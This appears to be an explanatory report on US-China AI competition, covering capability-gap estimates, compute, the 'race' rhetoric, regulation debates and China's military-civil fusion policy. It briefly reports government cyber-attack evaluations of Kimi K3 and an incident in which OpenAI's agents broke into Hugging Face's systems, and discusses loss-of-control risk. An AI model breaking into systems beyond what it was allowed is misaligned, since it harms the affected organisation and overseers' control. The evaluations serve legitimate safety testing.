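# US-China technology competition and civil-military fusion: effects on AI safety and cooperation

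## Dual-use technology, technology races and where the two countries stand

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and compete with each other in it. Their companies sell rival AI models, and their governments support and try to protect the industries that make the chips those models run on. Their armed forces want AI for intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations and weapons. Private companies build most of the technology, so both governments draw on civilian industry for military ends. This practice is generally called civil-military fusion, and China has an official policy called military-civil fusion.

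The rivalry can affect AI safety because it changes incentives. A company that fears losing its lead has a reason to cut testing short. A government that sees AI as a source of military power has a reason to refuse limits on it and to distrust a rival that proposes them. Companies and governments do not always act on these incentives. How much the competition weakens safety and cooperation depends partly on how close it is and what kind of competition it is, and public debate is often imprecise about both.

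### Dual-use technology

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Uranium enrichment is the standard example, because centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it further for a bomb. The two uses are even harder to tell apart in AI. An inspector can measure uranium's enrichment level, but civilian and military users can run the same AI model file, and often only their instructions differ.

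In tests, Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has both built a shop's website and broken into a simulated company network. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes a test in which seven AI models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Kimi K3 did so for $11.91. Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government testing offices, had the model attack a simulated network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small and poorly protected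 systems.

It can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used a Chinese model called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while agents from the American company OpenAI were breaking into its systems. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines. Once a developer has released such a model, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the product, and armies can use the model as freely as businesses can.

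Chips and engineering skills are both dual-use. A data centre can train a shopping assistant or a system that identifies military targets, and an engineer who can build one knows much of what the other requires. China's government pursues both civilian and military uses. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the US Congress in April 2026 that national programmes push AI into factories, hospitals and schools, while the military and security agencies seek it for defence and attack.

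During the Cold War, new technology mostly flowed from the military to civilians. In the early 1960s, the Minuteman missile and the Apollo guidance computer used most of the integrated circuits that American firms produced, and consumer electronics came later. The Pentagon's research agency paid for ARPANET, which grew into the internet. Satellite navigation began as a military system. In AI, by contrast, commercial firms have the newest equipment, and armed forces buy from them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and chips, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

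### The security dilemma and the word "race"

Dual-use technology contributes to what the political scientist John Herz in 1950 called the "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, so that the other responds in kind. This can leave both worse off, with more weapons and less trust, even if neither wants a war. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI largely meets the second condition. A government that sees its rival fill a new data centre with chips cannot tell from outside whether they will be used to run customer service or to plan cyberattacks, and the rival may not have decided yet.

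People who say that the United States and China are in an AI "race" may mean different things. In an arms race, two states build up weapons, each sizing its arsenal by the other's, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. In a technology race, each side speeds up because it fears the other will be first to reach a goal, such as a moon landing or a decisively powerful AI system. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation.

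Commercial competition is about customers and prices, and citizens of the "losing" country can benefit from it. El Financiero reports that Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have also adopted Chinese models. But Chinese models are not always much cheaper than American ones. On the coffee-shop task, OpenAI's budget model cost $4.35 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max cost $4.08, while Anthropic's Fable 5, the most advanced American model in the test, cost $48.99.

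Many scholars reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that their writers tend to agree on this point. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, closer to electricity than to a missile. Many of them use "technology race" instead. They accept that such a race can contain an arms race in military applications, such as autonomous weapons. Hatz cites few sources for this agreement, so "consensus" would be too strong a word. But the writers' rejection of "arms race" carries some weight because they find the nuclear comparison useful in other respects.

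The objection is about classification and should offer little reassurance. The military uses the same models and chips as everyone else, so commercial progress also increases military capability and gives a rival reason to react. If military AI were a separate product, the arms race could be separated from the wider technology race, and military AI could be counted as missiles were.

Mixing up the three senses also leads to bad inferences. When Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that it had "all but erased" the American lead in a contest with perhaps the highest stakes since the nuclear bomb. The evidence was that Kimi K3 had passed the best American models on a leaderboard for front-end coding, the commercially valuable skill of building the visible part of a website. UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind on tests of cyberattack,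 which bear more directly on security. It reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in a browser engine, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20 cases.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap are usually given in months. "Seven months behind" means that the best Chinese model now performs about as well as the best American model did seven months ago. It does not measure how long China will need to reach today's American level. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, that depends on talent, the speedup that AI gives its developers, and how fast such factors grow. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* treats the lag as a forecast when it puts Chinese models six and a half months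 behind and tells readers to expect today's American capabilities from China in about six months. That forecast may come true, but the measured lag does not establish it.

The main measurements come from CAISI (2026), UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's newest result is in *Open-weight models*. "Frontier" here means the most capable models at a given date, and "closed" models are those whose developers keep the parameters private.

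| Source and date | What it compares | Abilities tested | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, from 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Chinese models with the US frontier | General | 7 months on average (lowest 4, highest 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the US frontier | Cyber, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models with best closed models | General | 4 months on average |
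| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's four months, the smallest figure, is the lag between the best open-weight models and the leading model, not between countries. OpenAI has released open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its own closed. But the open models near the top in spring 2026 were mostly Chinese, so the figure is indirect evidence about China. The method also favors the follower, because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch adds that open models tend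 to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the leading model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, is about two months behind the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report and eight months behind on CAISI's. In CAISI's evaluation, it scored 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. CAISI is an office of the US government and not a neutral party, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing results, which makes its selection less suspect than a developer's own. The eight-month estimate covers publicly released models in five fields and does not account for price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper than the most comparable American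 model on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs.

The four-to-seven-month gap that UK AISI reports covers only cyber skills, and the institute warns against extending it to anything else. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one five months older. On the long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a model almost seven months older, but DeepSeek V4-Pro fell outside the range, doing worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even then. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that UK AISI measured through most of 2025. The institute declined to predict whether open models would also match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

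Comparing release dates probably understates the US lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies often hold back their strongest models for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so it adds two months to the US lead. The two-month figure is one writer's guess, but adjusting the lead upward seems right.

Other figures look contradictory because they use different units. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. A gap of a few percent can easily correspond to a lag of several months. In spring 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, a difference of 5 percent. That is about as large as the average gap that Epoch equates with a four-month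 lag. Percentage differences on the index mean little in any case, because it has no natural zero.

By late November 2026 the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, a score of 47. The other large American developers scored in between. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in ways that put Chinese models somewhat further behind. The article also projects that the lag may be nine months if China loses access to American chips and models. For general ability, the 2026 evidence best fits a lag of six to eight months by release date.

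### Compute and chipmaking

The gap in compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, is much wider. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. The estimate measures ownership by companies and excludes smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese developers rent in other countries' data centres.

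The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American AI companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including rented capacity, according to ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours gives the same ratio, but for the two countries as a whole. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American advantage at 10 to 100 times, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

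China trails the US by less than its limited compute would suggest. The institute estimates from past trends that a sixteenfold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover about half of it through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The remaining six and a half months closely matches the measured gap. This match is weaker support for the explanation than it appears, because evidence on distillation is scarce and several leading Chinese companies deny relying on it. ChinaTalk suspects that developers who are behind also gain in other ways, such as buying training data months later at a fraction of the price.

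American firms, above all Nvidia, design the leading chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China is "right behind us", but he has an interest in saying so because he wants to sell chips there. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, agreed that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures of speed and data transfer, but still found major bottlenecks. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that does not remove these bottlenecks. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, identifies the supply of advanced chips and memory as the limit on Chinese computing power. Cheap electricity only helps to run less efficient chips.

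US export controls are one cause of the chip shortage affecting Chinese companies. In response, DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, Tom's Hardware reports. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it cannot get enough advanced chips.

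## The claim that the United States must win an AI race

American officials often describe this competition as a race that the United States must win. They usually argue that whoever leads in AI will gain lasting economic and military power, and that rules that slow American companies give that power to China. The first claim does not imply the second, and the US government has not always held both.

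### How the claim developed

In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of technology executives and security experts chaired by Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. It asked mainly for money and people, including $32 billion a year for non-military AI research by 2026. It did not treat safety as an obstacle, and called for more testing of military AI, stronger privacy protection, and commitments from China and Russia that only humans would order the use of nuclear weapons.

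The argument against regulation became much more prominent in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many public tests. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call. Investors were reacting to a reported training cost of about $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American competitors. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the full cost of development was probably much higher. The $6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1.

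Trump had just cancelled Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. On the day of the crash, David Sacks, his adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies and China would obviously not have done the same to its own. R1 was poor evidence for this. Biden's order mainly required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, and Sacks gave no example of a model that it had delayed. China also had binding rules for AI services by then.

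In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan compared AI to the space race and argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. It told federal agencies to look for rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend AI-related funds. But the administration did not treat all safety work as an obstacle to winning. The plan also called for research into how to understand and control AI models, and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test the most capable ones for cyber and biological dangers.

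Trump's own statements in autumn 2026 were blunter. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, citing AI's growing part in building new AI and the July attack on Hugging Face. According to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Two days later Trump answered on social media. Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) reprints the post, in which he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

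Trump's tone had softened by November. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) records an interview he gave to the columnist Ross Douthat in the White House three days after his party lost both houses of Congress. Douthat asked whether the country should accept the risks of AI in order to stay ahead of China. Trump replied that the risks were manageable and that he did not mind guardrails, but that he would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position", according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He added that China had no such restrictions. His new willingness to discuss guardrails may not change much else, because someone who believes that China has no rules can object to any American rule as a handicap.

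### The case for winning

The strongest military argument rests on the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out this argument, although it opposes racing. AI systems already help engineers to build better AI systems, which can then help more. If this cycle becomes fast enough, an "intelligence explosion" could take the leading developer from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches capable humans at most mental work, to superintelligence, which far exceeds them. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. The leading state might be able to find its rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, either of which would leave the rival without a reliable nuclear deterrent.

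Experts disagree about whether even superintelligence could do this. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces, and other analysts expect spies to steal the leader's advances before it can use them. But the argument does not depend entirely on superintelligence. A. F. K. Organski argued in the 1960s that peace is more likely when one side is clearly stronger, because the stronger side can get its way without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to attack. On this view, a comfortable American lead in ordinary military AI would also be worth having.

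A second argument concerns values. People increasingly get information and advice from AI models, and developers decide how those models treat contested subjects. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to ensure that "American-led AI" prevailed over "CCP-built" AI, referring to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that outcome, but Chinese law supports its point by requiring companies that offer AI services to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". If a country's schools and offices rely on Chinese models, students and workers may absorb the party's view of Taiwan. Open-weight models are a partial exception because anyone can retrain them, though most users will probably keep the model they are given. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained the Chinese model R1 to remove its political censorship.

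The third argument is that falling behind an authoritarian state is worse than falling behind a democratic one. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that some authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armed forces, spying and surveillance. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that pausing AI development in the United States would "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values. This argument is a serious objection to a pause by the United States alone, but it has less force against a pause that both countries observe or safety rules that delay a company by a few weeks.

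Rendall and colleagues give three reasons for not racing. The United States might lose. A race might start a war, because each government would fear a sudden shift in power and have little reliable information about the other's strength. And humans might lose control of the winner's AI systems. This last danger most weakens the case for winning, because being first gives no protection against it. An American company that cut its safety work to stay ahead of China could itself cause the loss of control.

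### China's stated aims

China's leaders also use the language of competition. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and make China the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Chinese word, *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", which would be a less ambitious goal. The plan also aimed for a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan a year, then about $150 billion, by 2030. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he told it to master advanced chips and basic software, and to prepare for "unprecedented risks and challenges".

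The "AI Plus" programme, which China's State Council launched in August 2025, aims mainly to spread the use of AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and administration. Its main targets are for uptake of new AI devices and software agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It has no comparable target for building AGI.

Abroad, China presents itself as a defender of countries that the United States might shut out. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and in July 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. At the UN Security Council in 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing others' development. At the British AI safety summit later that year, a Chinese vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, said that all countries have an equal right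 to develop and use AI.

Chinese officials have therefore supported cooperation on AI risks while resisting limits on development. Abiri reads the 2023 initiative as a warning against any framework that could contain China's progress. This resembles the American objection to limits, since each government fears a binding rule would hold it back more than its rival. Trump has gone further, claiming in a post that Xi announced China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026) reproduces the post, which neither quotes Xi nor gives the source of the announcement. Even if Xi said this, the statement does not describe Chinese law.

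### Whether both countries have the same goal

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American executives and officials had described a race to superintelligence without good evidence that China's government was in one. He also warned that the story could become true, because Chinese leaders would have a reason to start racing if American leaders announced that they were racing for decisive power over China. More than a year later, Rendall and colleagues still found that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

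The evidence on government policy supports this view well. The 2017 plan and AI Plus are mostly about industry, and a large secret project would be hard to run with so few advanced chips. But at the company level, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence. Outsiders also know little about how the Chinese leadership makes decisions. Abiri concedes that scholars must infer Beijing's intentions from speeches and rule changes, yet he reads Xi's speeches as treating AI as a contest for national survival. Abiri and Ó hÉigeartaigh may both be partly right, because a government can compete hard for industrial strength without aiming at superintelligence.

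Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters as much as the race story implies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied how new technologies have changed the balance of power since the eighteenth century. He found that general-purpose technologies brought the largest gains to the countries that spread them across their economies, which were often not the countries that led in the most advanced industries.

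In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the stronger economy. Ding credits American colleges and technical institutes, which trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who took machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another. Japan later outdid American firms in consumer electronics and memory chips, but it did not overtake the United States, as many Americans had expected it to, partly because American businesses adopted computers more widely.

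If AI follows this pattern, the country whose hospitals, factories and small firms use it well will win, and a seven-month lead in the best model will matter little. China's AI Plus programme is an attempt to win that kind of competition. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, so the programme addresses a real problem.

But his cases unfolded over decades, and none involved a technology that could design its own successor. If AI causes an intelligence explosion, being first could matter more than it did with electricity or computers. The value of being first therefore depends largely on how fast AI can improve itself, which we can't determine from history.

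### Whether China has no guardrails

Trump has said more than once that China has no guardrails. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*, he told Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail" and that "you can do anything in China". According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, when Douthat objected in November that China had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, Trump answered that whatever Xi says there is law.

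Chinese law regulates AI companies, contrary to the claim that it does not. Since 2022, companies have had to register influential recommendation algorithms with the government. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services, such as chatbots, have had to pass a security assessment and follow strict content rules. A February 2024 technical standard for the tests requires at least 2,000 questions, and a model must refuse at least 95 percent of those on a list of forbidden subjects. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video. The US Congress had passed no comparable licensing law by autumn 2026.

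These rules have sometimes delayed Chinese companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the 2023 measures "quite heavy-handed", and Abiri repeats his example of Baidu, which waited roughly six months for approval of its chatbot ERNIE. The wait became much shorter for other companies. Eleven had approval within three weeks of the rules taking effect, and by March 2025 the government had registered 346 services. Regulators had also weakened the rules before adopting them, dropping a general licensing requirement and a demand for truthful output that no developer could have met.

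Trump has a better case if "guardrails" means protection against the dangers that Amodei described. The Chinese measures of 2023 deal chiefly with political content, personal data and public order, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square may still help someone break into a computer network. The measures also apply only to services for the public, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without passing the same assessment.

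Chinese companies also have little protection against the government. The party can tighten or waive a rule when it chooses, which is roughly what Trump meant by calling Xi the guardrail. Courts limit an American president more: Yeni Şafak reports that a federal judge ruled against the Trump administration's decision to bar Anthropic from government work. So China regulates AI more heavily than Trump claims, but an American negotiator could not cite its existing rules as proof that it guards against a loss of control.

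### Whether regulation loses the race

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to stay ahead. He calls its result "mutually assured deregulation", after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction. One government removes rules because it fears that its rival will move faster, and the rival responds by relaxing its own. Each then has more reason for fear, and neither wants to sign a treaty that might bind it more than the other. Both countries end up with dangerous technology, weak oversight and no lasting lead.

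Some events fit this description. Trump cancelled Biden's order in the name of American leadership. China softened its 2023 rules, and Reuters described the change as a sign that Beijing wanted to support the industry. The State Council announced in 2023 and 2024 that it was preparing a general AI law, then left it out of its 2025 plan. International agreements have stayed weak. Abiri points out that the declaration from the 2023 British summit made only one binding commitment, which was to meet again. According to Townhall, a conservative commentary site, all the G20 countries, including China, agreed in August 2026 to non-binding principles that discourage new AI regulators. If that account is right, the United States and China have found it easier to agree to limit regulation than to slow AI development.

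It is harder to show that one government's deregulation caused the other's. China was also trying to revive a weak economy in 2023, which would have been reason enough to regulate its technology companies lightly. The clearest statements linking deregulation to competition with the other country come from the American side.

Abiri argues that giving up rules makes sense only if three assumptions are all true, and he rejects each of them. The assumptions are that the lead gained will last, that the rules slow companies down considerably, and that being first adds more to security than the missing rules take away.

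Abiri argues that a lead would not last, and cites Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from anonymous models. The best American model's advantage there over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. These figures overstate how far the lead has disappeared, since Chinese models lag by about seven months. Still, seven months is a short lead to gain from years of weaker oversight. Abiri accepts that weakening oversight could be rational if even a year of superiority were decisive, so the possibility of an intelligence explosion matters as much to his argument as to Ding's.

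Abiri's evidence that rules place little burden on companies is mixed. He cites the US Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months after Congress gave it more money and fixed deadlines. This is evidence that regulators can work faster, but companies would still get drugs to market sooner without any review. He also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main source of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. British financial firms that completed a supervised trial programme attracted more investment than others, perhaps because they were better firms to begin with. He acknowledges that badly designed rules can be expensive, as American banks found after the 2008 financial crisis.

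His narrower conclusion is more convincing. How much a regulation slows a company down depends on what it requires. A duty to report serious accidents takes some staff time, while a year-long licensing process could make an American company lose its lead. People who say regulation would make the United States lose the race rarely specify which kind they mean.

Abiri expects weak oversight to raise the risk of cyberattacks and propaganda first, then of biological weapons, and finally of losing control over AGI. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports part of this prediction, and America's lead over China did not prevent it. The attack does not show that a particular law would have stopped it, but it is a clear example of a danger from the leading country's own AI systems.

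### The effect on American legislation

In 2025 Congress resisted the appeal to national security, which Abiri calls a "nearly irresistible" argument against regulation. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters argued that different rules in fifty states would help China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senators had listened to Republican governors who wanted to keep their powers, and to people worried about children's safety and the unauthorised use of musicians' voices. Few of these opponents denied that there was a race with China, but they thought other things mattered more. This suggests that the race argument is less powerful when a law protects voters from harms they already recognise.

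California and New York then went ahead with their own AI safety laws. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. In December Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, after agreeing with legislators to amend it in 2026. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has therefore adopted the kind of rule that opponents warned would cost the United States its lead. American models have kept their lead since then, but this is weak evidence that such laws are harmless, because they are light and companies have had little time to feel their effects.

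The argument has been more effective in the White House, where Trump can act without Congress. Lautier describes Trump's order of December 2025, which directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asks Sacks to draft a single federal law to replace them. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the outcome depends on judges and Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Trump has said he is willing to work with them on AI safety, but in the same interview, quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he also said that if the United States does not have the technology, "China's going to have it".

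## China's military-civil fusion: the policy and what procurement records show

Through its policy of military-civil fusion (MCF), the Chinese government tries to get companies' inventions to the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), quickly. American officials who describe AI as a race often assume that whatever a Chinese company invents will soon reach the PLA. In 2023 and 2024 the PLA bought AI from hundreds of companies outside the traditional arms industry, many of them small and new. But state-owned arms makers still won the largest contracts, and researchers disagree about how much the policy has achieved.

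### From Deng Xiaoping to Xi Jinping

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping, who was becoming China's most powerful leader, introduced "civil-military integration" (*junmin jiehe*). Arms factories belonged to the state and were separate from the rest of the economy. Deng encouraged them to make civilian goods as well, to help the economy and make the factories more efficient. Changhong, a radar factory in Sichuan, became one of China's largest makers of television sets.

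According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), President Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" (*junmin ronghe*) in 2007. Deng Xiaoping had mainly wanted the arms industry to help the civilian economy. Hu's successor, Xi Jinping, also wanted civilian companies to help the PLA. In November 2013, a year after Xi became party leader, the party promised to guide strong private companies into military research, production and maintenance. Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017 the party set up a central commission, chaired by Xi, to oversee it, and in October it added the policy to its constitution.

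Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai saw this attention, including the new commission, as a sign that the policy was not working well. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they argued that Xi stepped in because the arms industry was still largely cut off from China's best technology companies after thirty years of similar reforms.

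Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" (MCF) less often in public. McFaul and colleagues could not establish why, but they found that the government's goals had not changed. One likely reason is that the United States began citing MCF as grounds for blacklists and visa bans, so Chinese companies and universities had less to gain from advertising their part in it. Xi still speaks of building "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", which means much the same thing. The new wording makes the policy harder for outsiders to follow because they can no longer find it by searching for its name.

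### How the policy works

Fusion is partly a change in how the PLA buys things. For decades only state-owned arms makers were eligible for most major weapons contracts, and the PLA usually chose one without a competition. Since 2015 it has been opening public platforms where other companies can find its tenders and bid. Many of the contracts are small, but a company that does one well may be invited to bid for work that the PLA never advertises. Military work can also be more profitable than civilian sales, which face more competition.

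A company needs a certificate to develop or make advanced weapons, and only about 1,000 private companies held one in 2016, according to CNAS. Simpler work does not require this certificate but may still involve strict secrecy rules. As of 2021, companies with foreign investors, including those from Hong Kong and Macau, could not get the licences they needed to take part fully. This excluded many of China's leading technology companies because they had raised money abroad. Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity company, gave up its American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to show loyalty.

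Civilian companies that adapt their products for military use can also receive government subsidies and tax breaks, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Between 2015 and 2021, public and private investors set up more than 35 funds for companies involved in fusion, with a combined target of about $68.5 billion. The funds probably spent much less than that, since CNAS found some evidence that funds left money unspent or overstated how much they had raised. Part of the money may also have gone back to the state-owned arms makers that the new companies were supposed to compete with.

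Universities do much of the research. Seven of them, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, have worked closely with the arms industry for decades:

- Beihang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, in Beijing
- Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University, in the north-east
- Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and Nanjing University of Science and Technology, in the east
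- Northwestern Polytechnical University, in Xi'an

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the seven universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence", whereas most leading Chinese universities answer to the Ministry of Education. One of the seven, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, teaches courses on target recognition and intelligent rocket systems. Under military-civil fusion, the state defence-industry agency has also signed agreements to jointly develop civilian universities, and many universities have opened defence laboratories. Several hundred universities now receive military funding, teach military students or do some defence research.

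Officials also want military and civilian technical standards to match, so that a civilian part or data format works in military equipment without a redesign. Local governments have opened industrial parks where companies and military institutes can work together, though their rules vary. In Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry, the military set up a small "rapid-response" group to find useful commercial technology. The group resembles the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying from technology companies.

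American politicians have often claimed that Chinese law forces companies to share technology with the military. As vice president, Mike Pence said that companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made the same claim in January 2020. CNAS found no such law. The party constitution only lists fusion among several national strategies, and it binds party members, not companies. The National Security Law of 2015 requires every citizen and company to protect national security, but it does not mention handing over inventions. China's legislature put a fusion law on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by 2018, but had made little further progress by 2020.

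The lack of a law gives a Chinese company little protection, because the party can pressure it in other ways. But companies have found ways to resist. When regulators demanded user data from Didi, a ride-hailing company, it first stalled and then delivered the data on paper, which made it much harder to use. The government can force a company to surrender a finished product, but it will struggle to force engineers to spend years adapting it and fixing its faults. This is probably why the policy relies mostly on contracts and subsidies.

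### Intelligentized warfare

The technology is meant to help the PLA fight what Chinese strategists call "intelligentized" warfare. They describe military modernization in three overlapping stages. Mechanization gave the armed forces modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. "Informatization" linked these with computer networks and sensors. "Intelligentization" (*zhinenghua*) adds AI and other new technologies so that the PLA can analyse the data from those networks, decide faster and strike more accurately.

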